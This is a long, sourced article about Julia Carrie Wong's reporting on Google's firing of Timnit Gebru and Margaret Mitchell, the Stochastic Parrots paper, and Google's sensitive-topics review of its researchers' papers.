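# Julia Carrie Wong, Margaret Mitchell's 2021 firing and Google's Ethical AI team

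## Julia Carrie Wong and the dismissal of Timnit Gebru

Julia Carrie Wong is a journalist who covered technology and labour for the Guardian. In December 2020 she reported on the protest after Google ended the employment of Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for research on bias in AI systems. Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team, which studied bias and other harms of AI. Google fired Mitchell in February 2021, eleven weeks after Gebru's departure. The two departures started a long argument over whether a company can pay researchers to study the harms of its own products and still let them publish what they find.

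Before joining the Guardian, Wong was a news and politics writer at SF Weekly and had freelanced on Bay Area politics and the tech industry for Salon, the New Yorker and others. Roush (2021), in *Guardian reporter Wong leaves tech beat*, dates the move to 2015. The Guardian announced her as one of three new technology reporters for its San Francisco bureau (Adweek, *Guardian US Boosts Tech Reporter Ranks*). She often wrote about Facebook. In an interview summarised by Talking Biz News, she said she received dozens of hate mails, including a rape threat, after writing about white nationalist groups on the site. By April 2021 she was the paper's senior technology reporter, and Hendrix (2021), in *The Sunday Show*, interviewed her about a series based on the documents of Facebook whistleblower Sophie Zhang.

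Mitchell started the Ethical AI team as a small group in late 2017, according to Simonite (2021) in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, a long reconstruction for Wired. She had earlier worked at Microsoft on an app that described the world aloud to blind people, and had noticed that a system in training labelled a pale-skinned figure a "person" and a dark-skinned one a "Black person". She moved to Google in 2016 to work on such faults full-time. In February 2018 Gebru, then at Microsoft, and Joy Buolamwini of MIT published evidence that commercial software for detecting the gender of faces was nearly perfect on white men and highly inaccurate on Black women. Gebru hesitated to join Google until Mitchell offered to share the leadership of the team, and started in September 2018. The team grew to about a dozen people, including social scientists, within Google Brain, the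 company's most prominent AI lab. Its members devised Model Cards, which describe where an algorithm works and where it falters, much as a nutrition label describes food. They also helped remove gendered pronouns from Gmail's suggested replies.

### The Stochastic Parrots paper

In September 2020 Gebru and Mitchell learned that 40 Google employees had met to discuss the future of large language models, which are AI systems trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. Nobody had invited their team. Google had a financial interest in the technology, since its model BERT already helped run the search engine. That month Gebru wrote to Emily M. Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, to ask whether she had published anything on the ethics of these models. Bender had not, and the two decided to write something together.

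"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?" surveys other people's research, with 128 references, and reports no new experiments. "Stochastic" means governed by chance, and a "stochastic parrot" is a program that imitates language statistically without understanding what the words imply. The paper groups the dangers under four headings, which a reporter working from Bender's copy of the draft summarised in MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020).

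Gebru and her co-authors raised concerns about the carbon emissions from training large models. They cited a 2019 study by Emma Strubell and collaborators, who estimated that training a version of BERT once produced 1,438 pounds of carbon dioxide equivalent, nearly as much as a return flight between New York and San Francisco. The study's highest figure, 626,155 pounds, or the lifetime emissions of about five American cars, was for a method that searches automatically for a good network design, not an ordinary training run. Gebru and her co-authors also saw the emissions as a matter of fairness, because wealthy organisations get most of the benefit from very large models, while climate change hits marginalised communities hardest.

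The section on data went beyond the familiar complaint that text from the internet contains racist and sexist language. Social movements change vocabulary on purpose, and a model trained on a huge amount of existing text will miss the change. It will also miss the norms of peoples who write little online. Nobody can inspect a dataset of that size to learn what it contains, so the paper called any method that depends on data "too large to document" inherently risky. Gebru had raised this issue before, when she proposed that engineers write a datasheet for every dataset, as electrical engineers do for components.

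"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also argued that because companies can earn money from models that manipulate language more accurately, less research goes into systems that might understand it, or that do well on smaller, better-chosen data. Finally, it warned that fluent text can deceive readers, who tend to assume there is a meaning behind it. This helps anyone who wants to produce misinformation in bulk and makes honest errors harder to spot. The paper cited a 2017 case in which Facebook's translation software turned a Palestinian man's "good morning" into "attack them" and the man was arrested.

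In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) recommended weighing environmental and financial costs first, curating and documenting datasets, checking before development whether a planned system suits its stakeholders' values, and pursuing research other than building ever larger models. Mitchell expected readers to find the paper boring, and an academic who saw the submitted version told Simonite it was "middle of the road".

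Sources differ on how many people wrote the paper. MIT Technology Review counted six authors, four of them at Google. Dean's email to staff referred to Gebru and four fellow employees. Bender (2021), in the lecture slides *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, named six collaborators, making seven people including herself. The published version lists four names, including "Shmargaret Shmitchell", an obvious pseudonym for Mitchell.

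### From the order to withdraw to the "resignation"

Relations between Gebru and Google's managers were strained well before the paper. Two months after she arrived, she joined the employee walkout over Google's treatment of women. A discussion of the walkout on an internal email list led to a meeting with Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, and a human resources representative. In 2019 she, Mitchell and two others circulated a document on the treatment of women in the research teams. At one point she hired her own lawyers after a man accused her and a colleague of defamation; the two had warned managers about him. Some colleagues found her hard to work with. One researcher told Simonite that her behaviour was "very far outside the norm". Gebru thought the arguments forced people to pay attention to problems they otherwise ignored.

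In October 2020 she told Dean about the draft paper, and he replied that he "would definitely learn from reading it". She also told the communications department. The paper went through internal approval and then to a conference.

On Thursday 19 November, at about two in the afternoon, a meeting appeared in Gebru's calendar for half past four. There Megan Kacholia, a vice president in Google Research, told her to withdraw the paper or remove her name and those of her Google colleagues. The deadline was 27 November, the day after Thanksgiving. Kacholia then gave Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, a document listing the paper's faults and told him to read it to Gebru but not send it to her. He read it to her on Thanksgiving. According to Gebru's recollection and her notes from the time, the document contained no specific edits. It included objections that the paper handled topics "casually" and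 was too bleak, and a claim that Google had engineered all its uses of large language models to avoid the pitfalls in question.

Gebru spent the holiday writing a six-page answer asking how she could revise the paper. She sent it the next day under the title "Addressing Feedback from the Ether at Google", because she still did not know whose feedback it was. On Monday 30 November Kacholia wrote back asking her to confirm that the paper had been withdrawn or the names removed.

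On Tuesday Gebru sent two emails. In one, to Kacholia, she offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future work. Otherwise, she wrote, she would leave the company after taking time to make sure her team could cope. She later said on Twitter that she had asked to negotiate "a last date" after her holiday.

Gebru sent the other email to Brain Women and Allies, an internal list. Platformer published the full text in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. Gebru told colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity, because leaders faced "zero accountability" for ignoring them. She wrote that about 14 per cent of the organisation's hires that year were women, while Bengio had hired 39 per cent women despite having no incentive to do so. She described the order to withdraw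 the paper and asked whether anyone else had ever received feedback through a "privileged and confidential document to HR". She advised colleagues to work on making leaders accountable and to look for outside pressure, for example from Congress.

The following night one of Gebru's own staff messaged her: "You resigned??" In her personal inbox she found a reply from Kacholia, who refused the conditions and told her that her employment should end "faster than your email reflects". Kacholia added that parts of the message to the list were inconsistent with what Google expected of a manager. Google had already closed Gebru's work account. Gebru wrote on Twitter that Dean had fired her over the email to the list, and she said she had never offered her resignation, as VentureBeat reported. Dean wrote to staff on Thursday morning, 3 December: "We accept and respect her decision to resign from Google."

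### Dean's reasons and Gebru's answers

Dean's email, which Platformer also published, contains Google's fullest case against the paper. He complained first that the authors had shared it one day before the conference deadline, when Google required two weeks for a review, and had submitted it without waiting for comments. Gebru said she had alerted the public relations and policy staff before she started writing, heard nothing from them in two months except requests for updates, and sent the draft to more than 30 researchers. They may both be right, since telling people about a paper is not the same as entering it for formal review, and Gebru does not address the one-day figure in her email. But Dean also wrote that the paper "was approved for submission", so somebody at Google had cleared it. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, said reviewers had only ever checked his submissions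 for sensitive material, "never for the quality of the literature review".

Dean also objected to the paper's quality. He wrote that it discussed the environmental impact of large models but ignored later work that made them far more efficient, and that it raised bias but left out recent research on reducing it. MIT Technology Review found that the draft did mention several efforts to reduce the size of models and the computation they require, and to measure their bias, but that its authors judged those efforts insufficient. Dean may still have been right that particular newer papers were missing. Bender said she was "very open" to adding references. Such complaints are normally resolved by revising the paper, and Gebru had asked for that in her six pages. The conference's reviewers later accepted the work, and UW News' *Large computer language models carry environmental, social risks* (2021)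 announced its presentation for 10 March 2021.

Dean's and Gebru's accounts also conflict over the feedback on the paper. Dean wrote that the authors "were given feedback about why" it fell short. Gebru said that she heard an anonymous document read aloud and could not get an answer to her questions about it. "This is not peer review," she told MIT Technology Review on 14 December. According to Simonite, Google explained that managers feared she would spread the feedback around the company. In giving this reason for the secrecy, Google also conceded that there was some, which makes Dean's description of a "regular process" hard to accept as it stands. Simonite could not establish who decided to stop the paper or why.

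### The protest and the Guardian's article

The Guardian's article of 4 December 2020 was headlined "More than 1,200 Google workers condemn firing of AI scientist Timnit Gebru", and listings of the coverage name Wong as its author. It covered the open letter that employees and outsiders were signing in Gebru's support. *Google's targeted firing of Timnit Gebru* (alphabetworkers, 2020), a newsletter by former Google employee Bruce Hahne, includes the headline and a link to the article. *Google silences and then fires a Black artificial-intelligence expert* (CJR, 2020), a column in the Columbia Journalism Review, gives the same figure for employees, along with more than 1,500 academic researchers.

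The letter was published on the Medium account of Google Walkout for Real Change, which dated from the 2018 protest. Google staff signed through an internal page, and outsiders signed by email, preferably from an institutional address. The signatories accused Google of "unprecedented research censorship", as quoted by Gizmodo, and called on Google Research to strengthen its commitment to research integrity. A related petition by No Tech For Tyrants repeats the letter's demand for clear guidelines on how Google would review research. CJR described the letter as a call for Gebru's reinstatement. The quoted passages do not contain that demand, but the remaining members of the Ethical AI team made it two weeks later in an email to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

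Published signature counts differ because the totals rose quickly. On the morning of 4 December, Pacific time, Fortune (2020) reported about 1,400 signatures, nearly 600 of them from Google. MIT Technology Review's article on the draft, first published that day and updated on the 7th, gives more than 1,400 employees and 1,900 others. On 10 December, CJR still gave outdated figures of 1,200 employees and 1,500 others. As of 15 December, over 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 people in universities, industry and civil society had signed, so the employee count had more than doubled since the Guardian's headline.

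Pichai responded on 9 December with a memo promising to look into what had happened. He wrote that Google must "accept responsibility" for a prominent Black woman having left unhappily. Gebru read the memo as regret for how events had unfolded, without an apology for what the company had done to her.

### Wong's two posts

Wong also commented on the affair on social media under her own name. These comments were her opinions, distinct from her reporting for the newspaper.

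In the post that CJR quoted, Wong contrasted Gebru's exit with that of Andy Rubin, a former Google executive who, she wrote, got "$90m and a hero's farewell for credible allegations of sexual misconduct". Rubin has denied the allegations. The New York Times had reported the $90 million payment, and its report set off the 2018 walkout that Gebru joined. Gebru drew much the same contrast in her December interview, though she gave the figure as $80 million.

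Google would have to reply to the comparison that Gebru resigned, so there was no dismissal to compare. Kacholia's message weakens that argument, since she gave Gebru's conduct as a reason for ending the job immediately. Wong's claim that Google had fired Gebru for a "somewhat critical email" is less well supported. The email to the list was one of the grounds, and Gebru named it too, but she had also set conditions for staying, which Google had refused. Wong did not mention the paper or the ultimatum in her post. Dean's email offers some support for Wong's remark that Google had already admitted the problems Gebru complained of, since he wrote that he understood "the frustration about the pace of progress" on diversity.

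In another public post, Wong questioned Google's insistence on the word "resigned". Google based its claim on Gebru's email, in which she wrote that she would leave if Google did not meet her terms. Google did not meet them, but Gebru had proposed to leave later, after a period to settle her team. Google instead made her departure effective that same week, closed her account, and told her staff before she knew. Bengio, her manager, wrote publicly that he was "stunned". It is fair to say that although Gebru raised the possibility of leaving, Google decided when and how it happened, which is closer to what most people mean by being fired. Google had not changed its wording when Simonite's article appeared in June 2021.

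### The February article and Wong's change of beat

The Guardian also reported Mitchell's firing in February 2021. The listings that credit Wong with the December article name no reporter for the February one. Both of her posts are about Gebru, and without a byline or other evidence, there is no basis for attributing the February article to her.

Wong's job at the time does not settle the matter. She was still on the technology beat in February and left it at the end of April. Roush's report of the move, dated 28 April 2021, is reliable because it quotes her announcement that she was "very excited to start covering *other things*" and grateful to the Guardian for the chance. She stayed at the paper and wrote about the industry again in July 2021, when she covered deceptive Facebook advertisements with ties to a right-wing group.

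## How Google suspended and fired Margaret Mitchell

That February article reported the firing of Mitchell, who had worked at Google since November 2016. A computational linguist, she first worked there on ways to develop products that would not harm some groups of people more than others. In 2017 two colleagues with the same interest asked her to manage them, and the Ethical AI team grew from there. In Bloomberg's April 2021 investigation, *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog*, Alex Hanna, one of the team's researchers, gave Mitchell the credit and said, "This team wasn't started because Google was feeling particularly magnanimous."

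### Model cards and early complaints

Mitchell's best-known work from those years is the model card. People often use machine learning models that they did not train and cannot tell where those models fail. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that developers publish a short document, similar to a nutrition label, with every model they release. It would state what the model is for, which uses it does not suit, and how it scored on benchmark tests under different conditions. The separate scores matter because a program that classifies nearly all faces correctly may still make most of its mistakes on dark-skinned women, which a buyer could not tell from the overall score. Gebru was one of the paper's nine authors. In an interview for Tech Brew's *AI-ethics pioneer Margaret Mitchell on her five-year plan* (2021), Mitchell named Facebook, Salesforce,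 Nvidia and OpenAI among the companies that had started using such documents.

Mitchell met both support and resistance inside Google. Some colleagues complained to human resources about her personality, and she said an HR representative then told her she was unlikable, aggressive and self-promotional. Google said it found no evidence that anyone there had used those words. She also urged staff to write "facial analysis" instead of "facial recognition" because it was more accurate, but her team had to bring in people two levels higher before anyone took the advice seriously.

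In late 2018 Mitchell and Gebru told Dean that people at another institution had accused a man in his group of sexual harassment, that women held lower posts than less-qualified men, and that managers left women out of meetings. Mitchell added that the complaints about her personality had cost her a promotion. According to Bloomberg's sources, Dean said he had not heard the harassment claims and would look into them. He disputed that women were systematically in lower positions than they deserved, and that Mitchell's treatment was related to her gender. Soon afterwards Dean put the accused man in charge of a significant new research project, then fired him in July 2019 for what those sources called "leadership issues". Google called many of these accounts inaccurate. Mitchell's complaints about discrimination were more than two years old when she looked for evidence of it in January 2021.

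In the meantime, Google continued to promote Mitchell. It published a warm profile of her as the founder of the Ethical AI team, including an anecdote about her childhood love of the word game Boggle.

### The team's demands

After Gebru's departure, Mitchell led the team alone. She and her colleagues still believed Google could repair the damage, and Mitchell wrote an apology for Dean to deliver. On 16 December 2020, Hanna sent Pichai a letter on the team's behalf. *Google workers escalate fight over ouster of top A.I. researcher* (Eidelson and Bergen, 2020) quoted the letter's central complaint about Kacholia, who had ended Gebru's employment: "We have lost trust in her as a leader."

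The researchers wanted Kacholia out of their chain of management. According to CTV News' *Tensions in Google's ethical AI group increase*, they asked Google to offer Gebru a new, higher-level post, explain openly why she had left, and commit publicly to the integrity of its research. They wanted Dean and Kacholia to apologise to Gebru, and managers to take racial literacy training and stop describing her exit as a resignation.

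The team also asked Google not to punish anyone who had supported Gebru. WCLK's *Google AI Team Demands Ousted Black Researcher Be Rehired And Promoted* (2020) quoted the team's reason, that managers at Google often "harm and marginalize workers without outright firing them". Mitchell lost access to her account just under five weeks later.

### The lockout

On Tuesday 19 January 2021 Mitchell criticised Pichai on Twitter over a meeting he had planned with the leaders of historically Black colleges and universities. She wrote that a company that kept alienating Black women could try to undo the damage or "try to find more Black people to like you (the tokenism approach)". The same day Gebru tweeted that Mitchell's work email seemed to have stopped working. *Google takes action against another outspoken A.I. ethics researcher* (Kahn, 2021) reproduced another tweet, in which Gebru said that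 Google had not fired Mitchell "yet" but had told her she would have no access for at least a few days.

The first explanation came from an unnamed source in Axios' *Scoop* (2021), who said that Mitchell had been using automated scripts (small programs) to look through her messages for examples of discriminatory treatment of Gebru. Google's account sounded much worse. It told Axios that its security systems automatically lock an account when they detect a problem with the login credentials or when activity on the account triggers a rule about sensitive data. Google said that the day before its statement, the systems had detected that one account had "exfiltrated" thousands of files, meaning moved them out of the network without permission, and shared them with several accounts outside the company. Google said it had explained this to the employee and was investigating "as part of standard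 procedures".

Mitchell belonged to the Alphabet Workers Union, a minority union that about 200 employees of Google and its parent company had announced earlier that month. Some of its founders cited Google's treatment of Gebru as a reason for starting it. The union responded to Mitchell's suspension within a day in a press release, *AWU statement on retaliation against Margaret Mitchell* (2021). It described the suspension and Gebru's firing together as "an attack on the people who are trying to make Google's technology more ethical", and said that targeting the team's leaders called Google's commitment to ethics into question regardless of what the investigation found.

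The Alphabet Workers Union also objected to how Google dealt with the press. Google normally refuses to discuss individual employees, but it had publicly accused Mitchell of taking thousands of files while, by its own account, it was still investigating. This criticism is fair even if the accusation was true. The union did not say whether Mitchell had sent files outside the company.

Mitchell did not reply to reporters' requests for comment in January. On 5 February she tweeted a link to an email she had written to Google's press office on the day she lost access. In the tweet, which Black Enterprise later reproduced, she wrote that she was concerned about Gebru's firing "and its relationship to sexism and discrimination". VentureBeat quoted an email from the same period in which she called the firing "forever after a really, really, really terrible decision".

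### Marian Croak's appointment

While Mitchell waited, Google announced on Thursday 18 February that Marian Croak, a vice president of engineering, would lead a new centre for responsible AI within Google Research. The centre brought together ten teams, including Ethical AI, and Croak would report to Dean. In *Marian Croak's vision for responsible AI at Google*, Hejazi Moghadam (2021) wrote that Croak held more than 200 patents, in areas such as internet calling technology. She was one of the company's few Black executives. She had managed the reliability of Google's sites and brought public Wi-Fi to India's railways, but none of her earlier work dealt directly with AI ethics.

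The change met one of the team's December demands. *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn* (Grant and Bass, 2021) quoted an unnamed person as saying that Kacholia would no longer oversee the researchers. Google got little credit because of how the team found out. Several members told VentureBeat they had learned of their new boss from a press report late on Wednesday evening. One said they were "the last to know about a massive reorganisation", Silicon Republic reported in *Google VP Marian Croak named head of responsible AI research*.

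Croak did not mention Gebru or Mitchell in her video interview for the announcement. She said that people in the field disagreed a lot about whose definition of fairness to use, and that she wanted them to have the conversation "in a more diplomatic way". This could easily sound like a rebuke to researchers who had just lost one leader and were waiting to hear about the other. Gebru, who had confided in Croak, found it "incredibly hurtful to see her legitimizing" what Dean and his subordinates had done. Croak was more sympathetic in a staff meeting that day, reportedly saying that she respected Gebru and that what had happened to her was unfortunate.

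### 19 February 2021

The next day, Dean told staff in a memo that Google had finished its inquiry into Gebru's exit. "I understand we could have and should have handled this situation with more sensitivity," he wrote. "And for that, I am sorry." The new policies he listed included tying vice presidents' pay to diversity goals, new procedures for sensitive departures, and changes to the approval of research papers. Axios' *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry* (2021) reported that the company would not reveal what the inquiry had found or discuss Mitchell, who still worked there at that point.

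Dean expressed regret for the effect on Black and female employees but, as The National (2021) noted, did not apologise to Gebru directly, so he only partly met the team's demand for an apology. In a scornful tweet quoted in The Hill's *Google AI head apologizes for dismissal of top researcher* (2021), Gebru wrote that Google had fired her for asking for things and, three months later, was promising some of them "without holding anyone accountable".

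Within hours, Google fired Mitchell. Gebru said the company sent the news to Mitchell's personal email address. Mitchell tweeted that she was "in too much pain to articulate much of anything useful". According to Bloomberg's *Google fires researcher Meg Mitchell, escalating AI saga* (2021), she tweeted "I'm fired" a minute later. She wrote that Google's dismissal of Gebru had set off "a domino effect of trauma" for her and her colleagues, and she believed the company was increasingly punishing them for it. She told VentureBeat that she was "confused and hurting" and declined to say more.

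Google's research director for AI, Zoubin Ghahramani, and a company lawyer told Mitchell's team that she had been fired at a meeting called at short notice. They explained little, according to someone familiar with the meeting. According to The Business Standard's *Google fires second AI ethics leader as dispute over research, diversity grows*, the company told reporters that it had acted on the recommendations of investigators and a review committee. Google said it had confirmed "multiple violations" of its code of conduct and security policies, including "the exfiltration of confidential business-sensitive documents and private data of other employees". Hanna accused Google of running a "smear campaign" against Mitchell and Gebru.

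At an all-hands meeting after the firing, Dean said he took "some amount of responsibility" for the break in trust. He acknowledged that the team felt wronged by the order to retract the paper and "other subsequent events", and said his reorganisation of the AI ethics groups was not meant to "punish anyone".

### The case against Mitchell

Neither side disputes that Mitchell ran a script over email, that Google cut off her access in January, or that it fired her a month later. The account of the script first relied on Axios's unnamed source, but Kahn (2021) attributes it to Mitchell herself in *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group*. Mitchell was also openly hostile to the way Google had treated Gebru.

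According to Mitchell's side, she was collecting evidence of discrimination, while Google described a security breach. Both can be true, because a manager's mailbox contains many business documents and other people's private details, and anyone who copied a large batch of messages about Gebru would probably take some of each. It is also unclear whose mail she searched. The source in January spoke of "her messages", while Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* uses the broader phrase "corporate correspondence". Mitchell was presumably entitled to read her own mail, but not necessarily to send it outside the company.

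The most serious part of the charge was that Mitchell had sent files outside the company, and Google explained this part least. It did not say whether the external accounts belonged to a lawyer, a journalist, Mitchell herself or someone else, though most people would judge those cases very differently. Google also did not identify the files or the specific rules it said she had broken, and it did not release the investigators' findings. Mitchell did not address the external accounts in her tweets that day or her comment to VentureBeat. She said on Twitter that she had tried "to raise concerns about gender & race equality" and to speak up about Gebru, according to Black Enterprise's *Google's Research Manager Resigns After Firings Over Company's Diversity Practices* (2021). This gives a motive but does not establish what she did with the files.

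The dates give the charge of retaliation some support, but less than they first seem to. If Google gave its January statement on the Tuesday, as Axios's account implies, then "yesterday" was Monday the 18th. Google's systems would have flagged the account a day before Mitchell tweeted about Pichai's meeting, so the tweet could not have caused the alert. But she had been criticising the company since December, and the automatic lock does not explain why people at Google decided to keep her out for a month, describe the case to the press before the inquiry was over, and dismiss her instead of imposing a lesser penalty.

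Hanna thought Google would not have fired a manager who had copied as many files but never defended Gebru. She wrote that Google sheltered abusers, alluding to former executives accused of sexual misconduct, while "anyone who is willing to defend friends against discrimination" had to leave. The comparison is suggestive, but those were different offences. A proper test would be how Google had treated other employees who moved confidential files, and the company offered no such cases. On the public evidence, Mitchell probably broke some rule about data, but it is impossible to say whether Google would have fired her for that alone.

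### Resignations

Two Google engineers had resigned in protest over Gebru before the company fired Mitchell. Two weeks after the firing, Google employees published a letter supporting the Ethical AI team and its former leaders and urging Congress to strengthen protection for whistleblowers in AI research, VentureBeat reported. In an internal poll of Dean's staff seen by Bloomberg, 62 per cent approved of his performance on diversity and inclusion, down 27 points from a year earlier.

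The most senior person to leave was Samy Bengio, who had managed both Gebru and Mitchell and whom they regarded as an ally. He announced his resignation on 6 April 2021, after about 14 years at Google. Grant, Eidelson and Bass, who saw his email to staff, report in *Google AI research manager quits after two ousted from group* (2021) that he wrote about how difficult it was to leave and mentioned neither woman. He may have resigned in protest, since he had publicly said he was stunned by Gebru's exit. He may also have left because the February reorganisation had taken the Ethical AI team away from him and cut his responsibilities. Apple hired him within a month. Mitchell expected others to follow. She tweeted that day that her former colleagues had begun interviewing soon after the firings and "the job offers are just starting now", as quoted in Android Central's *Ex-Google AI manager heads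 to Apple after Timnit Gebru controversy*.

In May 2021 Croak announced that Google would double its AI ethics research staff to 200. The Ethical AI team had only about a dozen members, so the figure must refer to the larger organisation Croak ran. A year later, Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team* (2022) reported that Google would not give a headcount or a timetable. Croak said the teams were continuing to grow, but Hanna said of the doubling, "That definitely hasn't happened." Hanna too had left by then. In February 2022 she and Dylan Baker, a software engineer on the team, moved to the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru had founded.

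### Mitchell at Hugging Face

Mitchell left Google without severance pay and needed money quickly, so she pieced together consulting work. She first considered other large technology companies, where she had many friends. Contracting with start-ups led her to prefer a company that had built ethics in from the beginning to one where she would have to add it later. She chose Hugging Face, which runs an online repository where people share AI models. Tech Brew says she joined in August 2021, but Bloomberg reported that month that she planned to start in October, so Tech Brew's date is probably when the news came out.

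The company already recommended model cards, her invention, to its users. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said about a quarter of the 20,000 projects in its repository had them. He said he did not want "a side AI ethics team" that other staff would consult once in a while. Mitchell's first task was to build tools for checking whether training datasets are biased. She also took charge of data governance for BigScience, a project in which universities and other organisations were jointly developing a language model.

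Mitchell saw no contradiction between co-writing the Stochastic Parrots paper and helping to build a large language model. She wanted to slow technology down enough for people to think about it, and wanted governments to regulate it, but she called herself "very tech-positive" and said she loved building models. The BigScience group was already discussing the values at stake, and she thought data was among the hardest problems in the field. People whose writing ends up in a training set have no way to object. She hoped to address this within five years by working out how to find one person's text in a dataset and how to remove its influence from a model already trained on it.

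Prometheus Root's *Margaret Mitchell*, an undated online profile, lists her as Chief Ethics Scientist at Hugging Face and an affiliate of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society at Harvard. It mentions her place on TIME's 2023 list of influential people in AI, so it dates from 2023 or later, but it is not firm evidence of her position in late 2026.

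## Google's rules for reviewing its scientists' papers

Two months before Google fired her, Mitchell said that if the company blocked its researchers' papers for reasons good peer reviewers would not accept, it was "getting into a serious problem of censorship". Her remark appeared in *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research*, a December 2020 Reuters investigation by Paresh Dave and Jeffrey Dastin. The full text is in Insurance Journal as *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020). Dave and Dastin drew on internal webpages, correspondence and interviews with researchers, and most of what outsiders know about the rules comes from their work. Nothing suggests that Wong investigated the subject.

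### The standard review

Google's scientists need the company's approval before they submit any paper to a journal or conference. Reviewers look for problems such as disclosed trade secrets. They can approve the paper, ask for changes or turn it down. In the email to staff that Platformer published, Dean wrote that changes were common and that Google found some papers "unsuitable for submission". He added that Google had approved dozens of earlier papers by Gebru or her Google co-authors.

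Gebru's supporters at Google replied that hardly anyone kept to the two-week notice period Dean had accused her of ignoring. Vice's *Google's Firing of an Ethics Researcher Shows the Limits* reports that, in a letter published days after her departure, they cited internal data showing that most approvals came right before the deadline and 41 per cent came after it. Gebru submitted the Stochastic Parrots paper for review on 7 October 2020 and received approval the next day. The figures come from one side of the dispute, and Google did not immediately respond to Vice. If they are right, Gebru broke a rule her colleagues routinely broke, and lateness alone cannot explain why managers stopped her paper.

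### The sensitive topics review

In 2020 Google introduced a "sensitive topics" review for papers on certain subjects. Eight current and former employees told Reuters that it came on top of the standard review. Reuters could not date the webpage that explained the policy, but three current employees said it began in June. That was three months before Gebru and Bender started writing their paper, so Google did not create the policy in response to it.

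Researchers had to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing a sensitive topic, so the process could affect a project before there was a paper to review. Dozens of topics counted as sensitive, including analysing faces or sentiment (the feelings a text expresses), sorting people by race, gender or political affiliation, and studying Google's own services for bias. The list also included China, Iran, Israel, religion, COVID-19, the oil industry, insurance, telecoms, home security, location data, self-driving vehicles and systems that recommend or personalise web content.

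Google told its staff that "seemingly inoffensive projects raise ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues" more and more often. The consultation rule is reasonable for some of the subjects, such as software that guesses people's politics from their faces, which a researcher ought to discuss with a lawyer before building. It is harder to defend for bias in Google's services, because finding such bias was a large part of the Ethical AI team's job and the public relations department has an interest in what the team finds. Reuters reported that researchers had to consult the three departments, but not whether those departments could veto a project.

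Managers could also step in much later. One did so shortly before a paper was published, and Kacholia ordered the Stochastic Parrots paper withdrawn after Google had approved it. Reuters could not determine whether that paper had gone through the sensitive topics review.

### The paper on recommendation systems

Reuters counted at least three papers whose authors Google had asked not to cast its technology in a negative light. It had the most evidence about a study of recommendation systems, which choose the videos or articles each user sees. In the summer of 2020, as the paper neared publication, a senior Google manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone". The manager added, "This doesn't mean we should hide from the real challenges." One of the researchers later told the reviewers that the authors had "updated to remove all references to Google products". A draft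 that Reuters saw had mentioned YouTube, which Google owns.

The reporters also compared the draft with the published paper, "What are you optimizing for? Aligning Recommender Systems with Human Values". The draft included "concerns" that the technology could promote "disinformation, discriminatory or otherwise unfair results" and "insufficient diversity of content", and could lead to "political polarization". In the published version, this became a statement that these systems can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content", with no mention of polarisation.

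Both versions can be true. A system that spreads falsehoods under one design may spread accurate information under another, and the paper was about how to design such systems well. But readers of the later version couldn't tell that the authors had been worried.

The manager's messages do not prove that the manager told the authors to turn their list of dangers into a list of advantages. Someone read the correspondence to Reuters, and the passages Reuters printed concern the tone and the references to products. But it is unlikely that the authors decided on the change independently. The published paper also did not credit Google researchers, and Reuters could not find out why. They may have removed their names in protest, or Google may have asked them to, as it had asked Gebru.

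### Edits to two other papers

Another paper, on AI for understanding a foreign language, had mentioned mistakes by Google Translate. The authors softened the reference at the request of company reviewers, according to one source. In the published version, they wrote that they had used Google Translate and, in a separate sentence, that they had to "review and fix inaccurate translations". An attentive reader could still connect the two, so the change was fairly mild.

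"Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models" showed that a language model can reproduce text from its training data, including people's personal details and a page of a Harry Potter novel. Google's review of the paper took more than 100 emails between researchers and reviewers, and one employee called it a "long-haul". A person familiar with the draft said it had described how such leaks might infringe copyright or break European privacy law. The authors removed the discussion of those legal risks after the company's reviews, and Google published the paper in December 2020.

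Nicholas Carlini, one of the authors, gave a more detailed account in an email to hundreds of colleagues on 8 February 2021. Reuters saw the email and described it in a report published by BusinessLIVE, *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021). Carlini called the lawyers' edits "deeply insidious". The lawyers made the authors write "considerations" instead of "concerns" and "risks" instead of "dangers". The authors also had to delete the words "breach" and "sensitive", references to Google technology, and their finding that AI had leaked copyrighted content. Carlini wrote that when a lawyer makes academics replace a word like "worrying" with something nicer, "this is very much Big Brother stepping in".

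Google denied that the lawyers were trying to control the tone. It said it had no objection to the subject but had found some legal terms used inaccurately, so it had edited the paper thoroughly. This could explain the edits to "breach", which has a legal meaning, and perhaps to the passages on copyright, since whether copying infringes copyright is a question for a court, but not the edits to "concerns", which is not ordinarily a legal term.

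### Google's defence

Google declined to comment on the December investigation, so its defence here comes from Dean's statements that month and his remarks to staff in February. He said Google supported research on AI ethics. Its researchers had published over 200 papers on developing AI responsibly in the previous year, among more than 1,000 projects. He also said the company was working on its review process because "too many checks and balances can become cumbersome".

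About a fifth of Google's output dealt with the subject, so it is hard to argue that the company had banned it. But the numbers don't show what reviewers had taken out of those 200 papers, or how many projects researchers never started because they would have had to consult the lawyers first.

Dean's better argument was that a company may set a standard for work that carries its name. Journals reject papers too, and a serious mistake in a Google paper embarrasses Google. At the February meeting he told staff that the company wanted "responsible AI and ethical AI investigations", including studies of the environmental costs of technology. But he objected to authors citing data "off by close to a factor of a hundred" while ignoring more accurate figures and Google's efforts to cut emissions. In response, Gebru told Reuters that it was "a really bad look" for Google to be so defensive about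 a paper that many of its peer institutions had cited. Her reply does not answer Dean, because a widely cited figure can still be wrong.

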